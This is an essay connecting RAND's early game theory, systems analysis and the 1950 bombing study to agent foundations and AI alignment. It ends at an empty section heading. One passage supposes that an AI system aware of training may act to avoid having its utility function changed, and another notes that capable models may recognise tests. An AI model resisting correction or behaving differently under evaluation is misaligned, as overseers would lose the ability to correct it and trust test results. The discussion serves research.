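# Lessons from RAND for turning formal decision theory into usable alignment engineering

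## RAND, decision theory and agent foundations

The RAND Corporation is a non-profit research organisation in Santa Monica, California. From 1946 into the 1960s, its mathematicians, economists and engineers tried to turn formal theories of rational choice into advice on bombers, air bases and nuclear war, mostly for the United States Air Force. Some of this advice was good enough to change policy, though some was badly wrong. Since 2013, a much smaller group of researchers has tried something comparable for artificial intelligence (AI). Their field, agent foundations, seeks mathematical accounts of agents, goals and reasoning to make advanced AI safe. They draw on theory that RAND helped to build, above all expected utility and game theory, and face a similar problem of making theorems about ideal decision-makers useful to people with actual decisions to make.

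### The RAND Corporation

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, believed that scientific planning had to start years ahead of the weapons. In October 1945 he met the head of the Douglas Aircraft Company and several engineers to plan a permanent research group, according to *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997). By March 1946 Project RAND (short for "research and development") was running as a division of Douglas under an Air Forces contract, and within two years it had more than two hundred professional staff.

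The arrangement did not last, because Douglas's managers feared that housing a privileged adviser to the Air Force would lose the company aircraft orders, and the researchers disliked working in a firm that cared mainly about products. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit, with a large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation. The Air Force remained its main source of money until 1962, but this did not give it control over RAND. When the Secretary of the Air Force tried to tighten control that year, RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, replied that the only alternative to RAND's terms was to close it down, and the Air Force gave way.

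RAND's aim was a "science of warfare". John Williams, who led its mathematicians, argued in 1947 that wartime scientists had succeeded with "small, isolated components" of the subject and that this justified attempting the whole. There was disagreement from the start about how far to go beyond the data. In December 1946 Williams and a few colleagues met to decide how to measure the "military worth" of a weapon or a plan. The Princeton mathematician Samuel Wilks wanted to stay close to what weapons physically do, and warned that results would become less reliable the further an analysis moved from such facts. Olaf Helmer, a RAND mathematician trained in philosophy, wanted methods for deciding under uncertainty that took human behaviour into account. The group mostly sided with Helmer, and Hounshell credits that choice with some of RAND's most outstanding research. But some of the later studies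 failed much as Wilks had warned.

The programme rested on a view of reason. In *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, a review of two histories of the period, Weintraub (2016) reports that its strategists and social scientists all assumed, though they seldom said so, that rationality, whatever it was, could be written down as rules that others could apply without judgement.

### Expected utility and a small game

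The most basic of those rules is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose an air commander values destroying a target at 100, turning back at 0 and losing the aircraft at −50. A mission with a 60 per cent chance of success, a 30 per cent chance of turning back and a 10 per cent chance of loss is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−50) = 55, and the commander chooses it if every other available mission scores lower. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) inspired much of RAND's early work, showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if by this rule.

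At RAND, Helmer asked the young economist Kenneth Arrow in what sense governments such as the United States and the Soviet Union have utilities, since they are not people. Arrow thought the question was easy and agreed to write up the answer. The result was *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), which proves that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can satisfy a few mild-looking conditions at once.

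Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, a bomber can reach its target by a northern or a southern route, and the defender has enough fighters to guard only one. The table gives the percentage chance that the bomber gets through.

| | Fighters in the north | Fighters in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber flies north | 20 | 80 |
| Bomber flies south | 60 | 40 |

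The attacker wants the number high and the defender wants it low. Each side loses what the other gains, so the game is zero-sum.

An attacker who always flies north is guaranteed only 20, and one who always flies south is guaranteed 40, so 40 is the most a fixed choice can guarantee. A defender who always guards the north lets through at most 60, and one who always guards the south lets through at most 80, so the best fixed defense limits the attacker to 60. Because the two guarantees differ, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the attacker always sends the bomber south, the defender moves the fighters south. The attacker then does better in the north, the defender follows, and the cycle repeats.

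The solution is a mixed strategy, a random choice with calculated odds. If the attacker flies north with probability *p*, the bomber's chance of getting through against fighters in the north is 20*p* + 60(1 − *p*) per cent, or 60 − 40*p*. Against fighters in the south it is 80*p* + 40(1 − *p*), or 40 + 40*p*. Raising *p* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the attacker's worst case is best when the two are equal. Setting 60 − 40*p* = 40 + 40*p* gives *p* = 1/4, and the bomber gets through half the time whatever the defender does. If the defender guards the north with probability *q*, a bomber flying north has a chance of 80 − 60*q* and one flying south has a chance of 40 + 20*q*. These are equal at *q* = 1/2, where the chance is again 50 per cent on either route.

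Both sides have followed the minimax rule, which is to choose the strategy whose worst result is least bad. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees are equal, as they are here, in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. The pair of strategies is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Most people would not guess that the attacker should take the northern route, with its tempting 80, only one time in four.

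Nobody disputes the mathematics, but the result depends on four numbers and a list of two routes. The theorem can't be used to check whether the 80 should have been 55 or whether the defender has a third option.

It also matters that the game is zero-sum. Hounshell observes that a single nuclear exchange between two enemies seemed to fit the simplest kind of game almost perfectly, and that RAND's researchers could not formalise the messier cases, in which the number of players changes and the players learn. But two states that both want to survive are not in a zero-sum game, and when players' interests overlap, a stable equilibrium can still be terrible for all of them.

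Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example with two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for picking the lower number or 2 for a tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other then does best to drop to 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium is at 0, where each agent gets 2 and the users get the worst service possible, even though each agent wants very nearly what its users want.

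### Systems analysis

The core of RAND's work, on Hounshell's account, was systems analysis, which compared whole alternatives, such as bomber fleets or networks of bases, by cost and effect. Game theory was one tool among several. Weintraub credits the term "systems analysis" to Edwin Paxson, a RAND mathematician. The method grew out of wartime operations research, in which analysts found better ways to use existing equipment, for instance in the B-29 bombing campaigns. RAND applied similar arithmetic to forces that did not yet exist.

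In game theory the opponent also makes choices, and a solution has to hold up against the opponent's best reply. A systems analyst could instead take the enemy's defences as fixed and calculate how many targets each fleet would destroy for a given budget. But the analyst still needed a criterion, the quantity used to rank the alternatives. The fleet that destroys the most targets per dollar may bring home the fewest crews. RAND's staff ran into this so often that they had a name for working out what a study was optimising and what it should optimise, the "specification problem". Game theory was little help with this, since it also needs somebody to supply the payoffs. Charles Hitch, who ran the Economics Department, called game theory "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes.

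### Agent foundations

Game theory takes its players as given, whereas researchers in agent foundations study what makes a program an agent with goals of its own. They also study how an agent should decide if it can meet copies of itself or rewrite its own code, and under what conditions it would let people correct it or switch it off.

The second question becomes concrete when the two agents in the service game run identical code. An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only the effects of its own choice, so it treats the other's number as fixed and undercuts it. An agent that follows evidential decision theory also counts what its choice is evidence of. Since the copy will pick whatever it picks, it expects a payoff of 9 from picking 7 and 2 from picking 0, so it picks 7. Philosophers have argued over the two theories since Robert Nozick pointed out the conflict in 1969. Conitzer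 and Oesterheld complain, with some justice, that this literature gives little guidance on how to build a learning system that follows one theory or the other.

The research programme took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its chief executive recounts the institute's history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to reject that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. It focused on agent foundations from 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it gave priority to a more engineering-heavy line of research, which its leaders then judged to have "largely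 failed".

In 2023 MIRI changed course again, towards policy and public communication. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that staff had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. In summer 2024, Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team, including his own job. The change of course was a judgement about time more than a refutation of the theory, but Bourgon also conceded that the whole field, MIRI included, had made little progress relative to what the problem required.

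The work continued elsewhere on a small scale. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, lists Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Alex Altair and a few others as active in agent foundations, and estimates that most neighbouring theoretical programmes have ten or fewer full-time researchers. Much of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes $593,000 for Eisenstat's research, half of it through MIRI, and smaller sums for five other recipients in or near the field. Together, these grants total about $1.7 million of the round's $34.3 million. The same round included about $1 million for a technology and security centre at RAND. A March 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon University, the third in its series according to Iliad's *Announcing*, was planned for about 35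 people.

Governments and AI companies have put more money into a broader kind of theory. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of other funders. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards in February 2026, which went to 60 projects out of more than 800 applications. The fund was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information shape the behaviour of self-interested parties. The institute expected to open a second round in the summer, but it has since closed applications. Its page *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though other academic grants should follow.

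### Training, oversight and two decisions

This theory has to connect with alignment engineering, the practical work of training AI systems to behave as intended and checking that they do. A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that it uses to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each prediction to make the true continuation more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no stable tendency to be helpful or honest.

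Post-training tries to supply one. The model attempts questions and tasks, a scoring process grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward. People cannot grade millions of answers by hand, so developers often train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and use its predictions as the reward. For programming tasks, an automatic test can provide the reward instead. Either way, the model learns from a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want, which raises the same specification problem as the bomber fleet.

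Oversight is how people, or other AI systems, judge and correct what an AI system does. Developers test a model before release, run monitors that read its reasoning and actions while it works, and retrain it when they find faults. Some researchers also want to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge. Most effort in the field goes into practical work like this. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* puts the number of staff who work on aligning models by post-training at more than 500.

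Theory might inform at least two of the decisions these people make. One is which reward to use, and how hard to train on it before the gap between the score and the goal starts to do damage. The other is whether to release a model. That resembles an expected-utility choice, in which benefits and harms are weighted by their probabilities, except that much of the evidence comes from tests that a capable model may recognise as tests. The AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the Alignment Project's research agenda, points out that economists normally take a player's utility function as fixed, whereas training can change an AI system's utility function in response to what the system does. A system aware of this may act to avoid the change.

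The same agenda contains a good example of how a theorem can mislead. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll used minimax reasoning to prove that an employer who does not know what actions a worker has available gets the best guaranteed result from a linear contract, such as one that pays the worker a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that no available action can do the employer severe harm, which is what people most fear from advanced AI. If an engineer overlooked that assumption and used the theorem to decide how to reward an AI system whose abilities nobody fully knows, they would be worse off than if they had never heard of it. Similarly, RAND's analysts and the officers they advised often had a correct calculation but no easy way to tell whether it applied.

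## Game theory at RAND and the first prisoner's dilemma experiment

RAND's mathematicians were most successful with small-scale combat problems. Paul Erickson's history of game theory, which Weintraub reviews, describes their work on duels between aircraft, "silent" duels, and pursuits in which a fighter chases a bomber or one submarine hunts another. In such problems, one side's gain is close to the other's loss, and physics and equipment determine most of the rules.

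### A duel with one shot each

Two aircraft fly straight at each other from 1,000 metres, each carrying one rocket. A shot is more likely to hit at close range, but a pilot who waits may be shot down first. Suppose the better pilot's chance of a hit rises linearly from zero at 1,000 metres to 100 per cent at point-blank range, and the weaker pilot's chance is always the square of that. At 500 metres, their chances are 50 and 25 per cent. The better pilot scores 1 for being the only survivor, −1 for being the only one shot down, and 0 if both survive or neither does.

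If each pilot can see the other fire, a miss is fatal, because the opponent can then hold fire until a hit is certain. At a given moment, the better pilot's chance of hitting is *p* and the weaker pilot's is *q*. The better pilot's expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, if the better pilot fires first, and (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*, if the weaker pilot does. The better pilot therefore gains by letting the other shoot at long range, where both chances are small, and by shooting first at close range. The change comes when 2*p* − 1 = 1 − 2*q*, or *p* + *q* = 1. With *q* = *p*², this gives *p* ≈ 0.62, at a range of about 380 metres.

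The weaker pilot's calculation is the same with the signs reversed, so both should fire at the same range, although one is a much better shot. The better pilot can then expect a score of about 0.24. A better pilot who wrongly assumed the opponent was equally good would fire at 500 metres and expect a score of 0, losing the whole advantage.

The answer also depends on what the pilots can see. Two pilots who both have the better pilot's accuracy should fire at 500 metres if each can see the other's shots. If neither can tell whether the other has fired, any fixed range is a mistake, since an opponent who guessed it would fire just before. Each pilot should instead use a mixed strategy, waiting until the chance of a hit, *x*, reaches one third and then firing at a random point after that, chosen with a probability density of 1/(4*x*³). Five times in eight, the pilot will fire before the 500-metre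 mark.

To use any of this, an analyst has to know both accuracy curves, the number of shots, whether a pilot can see a miss, and the score for each outcome. Firing trials can measure the curves, and the equipment determines the number of shots and whether a pilot can see a miss. The scores take some judgement (a bomber may be worth several fighters), but an air force can at least discuss them. Few problems in nuclear strategy had inputs this good.

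### One hundred rounds for pennies

When players' interests partly overlap, the minimax rule no longer settles what they should do. John Nash, a young mathematician who worked with RAND, had proposed that the solution of such a game was an equilibrium. Two of his RAND colleagues, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, wanted to know whether real people would reach one. In January 1950 they had Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematicians, play the same game a hundred times, as Roth recounts in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993). The players could communicate only through their choices. The table gives the payoffs in cents, Alchian's first.

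| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If Williams cooperates, Alchian gets 1 cent by defecting instead of ½ cent. If Williams defects, Alchian gets nothing by defecting but loses 1 cent by cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. Over a hundred rounds it pays Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, whereas constant mutual cooperation would pay Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar.

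Games of this form are now called prisoner's dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the story behind the name to the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. In the story, two suspects are held in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept quiet than if both confessed.

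Alchian finished with 40 cents and Williams with 65. Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a student web page. These totals and the earnings are enough to work out how often each outcome occurred.

| Outcome | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 60 |
| Only Alchian defected | 18 |
| Only Williams defected | 8 |
| Both defected | 14 |

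Both players wrote comments during the game. Alchian began by expecting both to defect, while Williams saw the value of cooperating early and tried to teach it. Healy (2026), in *Incentivized Experiments*, describes a cycle in which both players kept defecting until Williams cooperated and Alchian followed. After a while Alchian defected again, and Williams punished him. The cycles grew longer as the game went on. Williams wrote "He's a shady character" after one defection, and later, "He can't stand success."

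Alchian objected that cooperation paid Williams twice as much as it paid him. "He won't share," he wrote. In *Fairness vs. Goodness* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, later prominent in agent foundations, reads the quarrel as one about fairness and sides with Williams, who was trying to get the largest total for the pair. Alchian has more of a case than Yudkowsky allows. Full cooperation would have left Alchian 50 cents behind Williams, but he ended 25 cents behind. Narrowing the gap cost Alchian 10 cents and Williams 35.

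Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the idea that people tend to play equilibrium strategies. They thought a principle of splitting the difference would fit such games better. But the table lists payoffs in cents, and the theory is about utilities. If Alchian disliked being behind, an outcome that paid him half a cent had less utility for him than the money alone would suggest, and he and his opponent were not playing the game in the table. However, an analyst can rescue almost any failed prediction by changing the payoffs after seeing the choices. A proper test requires establishing the players' utilities first, which is hard even in a small experiment with two colleagues playing for cents.

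Other RAND experimenters also had trouble with players' concern for fairness. Nash and three colleagues reported on another set of games in the early 1950s and advised using unequal payoffs so that players would have no obviously fair split to fall back on. Flood and Dresher's game already had unequal payoffs, but its players still spent much of their effort arguing about fairness.

### Nash's objection

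Flood and Dresher showed their results to Nash and printed his reply in their report. He objected that the experiment "really amounts to having the players play one large multimove game". A strategy in that game is a plan for all hundred rounds, including how to respond to the other player's earlier choices. Alchian's choice in round 40 could change what Williams did in round 41, so the experiment could not show how either would have behaved in a single round.

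Strictly, constant defection is still the only equilibrium outcome of the long game. Nobody can retaliate after round 100, so both players should defect in that round. That settles the last round, so nothing done in round 99 can affect it, and both should defect there too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Nash thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason through in this way.

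Nash suggested looking at a different pair of strategies, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every remaining round. Against an opponent using this strategy, Alchian does best by defecting only in round 100, which gains him half a cent. Williams can gain one cent in the same way. Cooperating throughout earns Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar, so neither has much reason to change, and Nash called the pair "very nearly at equilibrium".

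If the players don't know when the game will stop, the pair of strategies can be an exact equilibrium. A defection gains Alchian half a cent now and loses him half a cent in every later round, so he should keep cooperating if he expects at least one more round. Williams earns more from cooperation, but a defection gains him a full cent and then loses him half a cent a round, so he needs to expect at least two. If the chance of another round is always *w*, the expected number of further rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*). Alchian should therefore keep cooperating if *w* is at least 1/2, and Williams if it is at least 2/3.

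Nash predicted roughly what happened, including "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". According to the Stanford page, both men cooperated from round 83 to round 98, Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100. Nash was surprised by how much money they had wasted before that. "One would have thought them more rational," he wrote. Flood and Dresher said they were glad to have his comments but did not change their interpretation.

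Nash had the stronger argument about what the experiment tested. He also proposed fixing it by rotating the players and hiding the others' choices until the end, and later experimenters have done much the same. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, gave students a new random partner for each 60-second period. When students could make only one choice per period, mutual cooperation disappeared after about a dozen periods. When they could change their choice eight times in a period, they cooperated about 30 per cent of the time, and when they could switch whenever they liked, nearly 80 per cent. So equilibrium theory predicts behaviour well in a single round but badly in a long game with a known end.

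Nash's correction, however, created a new problem for anyone who wanted advice from the theory. As Friedman and Oprea explain, when patient players expect the game to go on indefinitely, cooperation is an equilibrium, but so are constant defection and many patterns in between. A planner who asked what the Soviet Union would do in a long rivalry would get many possible answers and no way to choose among them.

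Later experiments at the time did not settle how people behave either. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose 1957 textbook spread game theory beyond mathematics, had conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if the dilemma was repeated. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, a RAND paper, Lave (1960) discussed recent experiments that found little cooperation and so seemed not to support the conjecture. Lave also presented techniques that produced more cooperation, and attributed the contradiction to differences of method between economists and psychologists. If the way an experimenter ran the game could change the result that much, there was little hope of using it to infer how governments would behave.

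### Whether a country has a utility function

Alchian and Williams were individuals, but to model the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game, RAND's analysts needed payoffs for whole countries. That is why Olaf Helmer asked Kenneth Arrow about the utility of nations. Arrow was spending the summer of 1948 at RAND and still looking for a dissertation topic. According to Hounshell, he first replied that the economist Abram Bergson had already dealt with the matter. By July 1949 Arrow had turned his answer into a RAND memorandum, which became his dissertation and then his book.

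In the form in which economists now usually state Arrow's theorem, a method that has to work for any set of individual rankings of three or more options cannot meet these three conditions at once:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how its members order those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

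Majority voting can give a government inconsistent preferences even when each official's preferences are consistent. Suppose three officials rank bombers, missiles and submarines. The first prefers bombers, then missiles, then submarines. The second prefers missiles, then submarines, then bombers, and the third prefers submarines, then bombers, then missiles. As a group, they prefer bombers to missiles, missiles to submarines, and submarines to bombers, each by two votes to one. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give bombers a higher number than missiles, missiles a higher number than submarines, and submarines a higher number than bombers.

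A country can still have a utility function under some conditions. If it has one unchallenged ruler, it can have the ruler's. Majority voting can also produce one if the options lie along a single line, such as a level of spending, and each official has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. Analysts needed to show that a government met such a condition before writing down its payoffs, but skipping that step was much easier. Researchers now face a similar question about whether a trained AI model has a utility function.

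Charles Hitch found game theory "quite disappointing". He was not a neutral judge, because he ran a department that had its own methods to offer, but the record supports him on the large questions. Game theory worked for duels, where the inputs were measurable, but it helped little where the payoffs were guesses and the game had many equilibria.

### Linear programming

Other mathematics from the same circle did become everyday tools. In June 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematical adviser to the Air Force and a consultant to RAND, formulated linear programming, which means finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same variables. By August he had the simplex method for solving such problems.

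Suppose an airlift uses large aircraft, which carry 10 tons and need 6 hours of maintenance per flight, and small ones, which carry 4 tons and need 2 hours. The airfield can handle 100 landings a day, and the mechanics can supply 360 hours. With *x* large flights and *y* small ones, the planner wants to maximize 10*x* + 4*y*, subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 100 and 6*x* + 2*y* ≤ 360.

The permitted plans fill a four-sided area on a graph, and one of its corners is always a best plan. The simplex method starts at a corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better corner until no neighbouring corner is better. It might start with no flights, move to 60 large flights, which deliver 600 tons, and then move to 40 large and 60 small flights, which deliver 640. It stops there because the remaining corner, 100 small flights, delivers only 400.

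The solution also gives the value of relaxing each limit. One more hour of maintenance would add 1.5 tons, and one more landing would add 1 ton. A planner can use figures like these to decide whether to hire mechanics or extend the airfield.

The Air Force had practical reasons to want linear programming. The Berlin airlift of 1948 and 1949 cost 14 per cent of its budget, according to the history that Weintraub reviews, and its planners worked out the airlift's needs in linear programming terms. Linear programming also covered part of game theory, since any zero-sum game with a finite number of options can be rewritten as a linear program. Erickson argues that this made the zero-sum theory a theory of optimisation. Yet von Neumann and Morgenstern had intended it as an alternative to the optimisation they found in the economics of their day.

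### Dynamic programming

Richard Bellman gave up a tenured post at Stanford to join RAND full time in 1952. He worked on decisions made in stages, where each choice affects what will be possible later. His method, dynamic programming, starts from the last stage and works backwards. In Bellman's equation, the value of being in state *s* with *n* steps left is

*V*ₙ(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*ₙ₋₁(*s*′) ]

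Here *a* is an action, *r* is its immediate reward, and *P* is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′. The sum covers all possible next states. In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, for the available action that makes this total largest.

Suppose an aircraft has two days of operations left. If it is undamaged, it destroys 10 targets in a day of flying but has a 50 per cent chance of being damaged. If it is damaged, it can either fly, destroy 4 targets and remain damaged, or spend a day on the ground and be repaired.

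Repairs are pointless on the last day, so a sound aircraft is worth 10 targets and a damaged one 4. On the day before, a sound aircraft is worth 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 17 if it flies and 10 if it stays on the ground, so it should fly. A damaged aircraft is worth 4 + 4 = 8 if it flies and 0 + 10 = 10 if it is repaired. The crew should repair it, giving up four certain targets today for six more tomorrow.

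A planner could solve a two-day problem with common sense, but over 30 days, two choices a day make more than a billion possible sequences. By working backwards, the planner has to evaluate only two choices in each of two states per day, or 120 cases in all. This method becomes harder to use when there are many states. Fifty aircraft, each either sound or damaged, can be in over a thousand trillion combinations, a problem Bellman called the curse of dimensionality.

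The equation later became central to reinforcement learning, in which a program often has to act without knowing the probabilities. One common method, temporal-difference learning, replaces them with experience. After each step the program compares its old estimate of a state's value with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that total:

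*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α [ *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*) ]

Suppose a program has not yet learned the odds and estimates that a sound aircraft with two days left is worth 12. The aircraft flies, destroys 10 targets and comes back damaged. The program correctly values the damaged aircraft at 4, so the new total is 14, and with α set at 0.1 the estimate rises from 12 to 12.2. Over many trials with smaller and smaller adjustments, the estimate settles at 17. Some methods for post-training language models also learn a value estimate like this. Learning from experience removes the need to know the probabilities in advance, but somebody still has to choose the reward.

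Both kinds of programming suited an organisation with one budget and one chain of command. An airlift planner can count landings and mechanics, and bad weather, unlike an opponent, does not respond to the schedule. If the numbers are wrong, tonnage falls short within days and the planner can correct them, but nobody could check a payoff table for nuclear war that way.

### The dispute over influence

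Historians disagree about how much game theory affected policy. Hounshell calls RAND "unquestionably the leading center" for game theory between 1946 and 1962, but in his account the economists' work soon overshadowed it. Erickson, in Weintraub's summary, gives game theory more credit because it helped frame and solve problems in operational planning through the 1950s. Erickson also regards it as a loose collection of techniques and metaphors rather than a unified doctrine, which makes it hard to say what would count as its influence.

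*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, which Erickson wrote with five other scholars, treats game theory as part of a wider "Cold War rationality" that shaped how strategists and social scientists thought about nuclear weapons and made the Cuban missile crisis look like a game of chicken. Philip Mirowski and Sonja Amadae, historians who are more critical, are equally interested in how the Cold War and its military sponsors influenced theories of rational choice.

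These historians are partly measuring different things. Hounshell's and Weintraub's accounts contain little evidence that anyone chose a bomber or a war plan by solving a game, and Hitch's disappointment would be hard to explain if they had. The theory's vocabulary spread much more widely, notably through Thomas Schelling, who used small games to think about surprise attack. RAND's opponents used it too. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Michigan, who had built his own work on game theory, became one of the leading critics of Herman Kahn, the RAND physicist who argued that a country could survive a nuclear war and in some sense win it.

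## The 1950 strategic bombing study

To use game theory, RAND's analysts needed payoffs they could seldom measure. RAND's first large systems analysis, on how to attack the Soviet Union with atomic bombs, seemed to avoid this difficulty because its quantities were aircraft, targets and dollars. Frank Collbohm, who ran RAND, put Edwin Paxson in charge of it in 1947. The Air Force was then looking for a bomber to follow the B-29 and B-36. It chose the B-52, but design problems kept delaying the aircraft, budgets were tight, and the Navy was competing for the same money. A recommendation from RAND could help the Air Force a great deal or embarrass it.

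### What Paxson's team calculated

The study covered an imaginary air campaign in the late 1950s. *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove* (Szalai, 2014), a history of RAND's nuclear strategists, describes three main inputs besides cost: what each aircraft could do, how many would get past Soviet defences, and how well their bombs would cover the targets. At first the team compared six ways of flying the mission. Bombers could make a one-way trip or return, and in either case they could fly directly from home, refuel on the way or use intermediate bases.

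The team had little data on Soviet defences, so Paxson simplified the model by dropping the intermediate bases and considering only the first wave of attacks. Charles Hitch later recalled that Paxson saw the whole problem as "transporting bombs" at the lowest cost.

RAND's final report, completed in early 1950, addressed how to choose the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in an initial strike. The planner had a fixed amount of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb) and a fixed sum to buy and run the force for four years. In outline, dividing the budget by the four-year cost of one aircraft gives the fleet size. Subtracting the expected losses gives the number of bombs that arrive, and the damage depends on that number and the power of each bomb.

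The team worked through more than 400,000 combinations, about as many as eight factors with five settings each would produce. Hitch (1955) pointed out in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* that ten factors with four settings each give more than a million cases. Analysts therefore have to decide in advance what to leave out, mostly by judgement, and Hitch thought this was where most faulty systems analyses went wrong.

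The winning design was a turboprop, in which a jet engine drives a propeller. It weighed 170,000 pounds and cruised at 400 knots and 47,500 feet. The B-52 used pure jets, weighed nearly twice as much and cost more. RAND recommended buying the cheaper aircraft in large numbers and sending them all at once, in groups of ten, to overwhelm the defences. The technology was conventional. Hounshell calls the aircraft "World War II-type bombers", which is a little unfair, since no bomber of that war could cruise so high or so fast. RAND's argument depended on the number of aircraft. Paxson had already told the Air Force in 1947 that a large fleet of an existing type might lose more aircraft and still get more of them through.

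### An illustration

This table uses invented figures to show how such a result can arise and what can reverse it. Each aircraft carries at most one bomb, and every aircraft that reaches its target destroys it and returns home.

| | Cheap bomber | Advanced bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each aircraft | $4 million | $8 million |
| Chance of reaching the target | 50% | 80% |
| Fleet for $1,200 million | 300 | 150 |
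| Targets destroyed in one strike, with a bomb for every aircraft | 150 | 120 |
| Targets destroyed in one strike, with only 100 bombs | 50 | 80 |
| Targets destroyed in three strikes, with unlimited bombs | about 263 | about 293 |

With plenty of bombs and a single strike, the cheap fleet does 25 per cent more damage for the same money. With only 100 bombs, the cheap fleet loses half of them on the way and the advanced fleet loses a fifth. Sending the other 200 cheap bombers along as decoys doesn't change this if the defenders still shoot down half the aircraft at random. A limit of 100 trained crews has the same effect as a limit of 100 bombs.

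The number of strikes matters because surviving aircraft can fly again. After the first strike, the cheap fleet has 150 aircraft left and the advanced fleet has 120. After the second, they have 75 and 96, and by the end of the third, the advanced fleet has destroyed more targets in total. The cheap fleet also loses one crew for every target destroyed, while the advanced fleet loses one for every four.

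### Flaws in the study

Hounshell describes the criterion as the most damage for the least cost. Taken literally, that is impossible, because the cheapest plan is to do nothing, which does no damage. Paxson avoided the contradiction by fixing the budget, but the criterion still gave no value to the lives of crews and treated destroyed targets as the purpose of the war.

*A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952), an internal memorandum by a RAND analyst, called the targets in the various bomber studies a "heterogeneous assortment" and asked what destroying them was supposed to achieve. The aim might be to cripple the Soviet bomber force, slow an advance into Western Europe, wear down industry in a long war or break morale, and each aim called for different targets. In *Strategic bombing and the thermonuclear breakthrough*, Lewis (1981) judged that an atomic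 attack would probably not have knocked the Soviet Union out of a major war. If so, even the best available fleet by Paxson's criterion could have failed to do what the Air Force wanted it for.

The study modelled a single strike, whereas the Air Force's war plans called for a series of attacks. With only one strike, the study assigned no value to the return of aircraft, which favoured cheap ones. The four-year period also favoured cheap aircraft, because it made those that stay useful for decades, such as the B-52, which the Air Force still flies, look expensive.

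How far Paxson neglected the supply of bombs is less clear. Hounshell says that the analysis "ignored totally" how little fissile material the United States had. But the problem statement that Szalai quotes from an Air Force memorandum of April 1950 includes a fixed amount of such material. This is strong evidence that the model had some limit. Hounshell may still be right that Paxson ignored how low the real limit was. By Szalai's figures, the stockpile had grown from two bombs just after the war to only about fifty in the late 1940s. A limit changes the answer only if it is tight enough, as the illustration shows.

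### Why the Air Force rejected it

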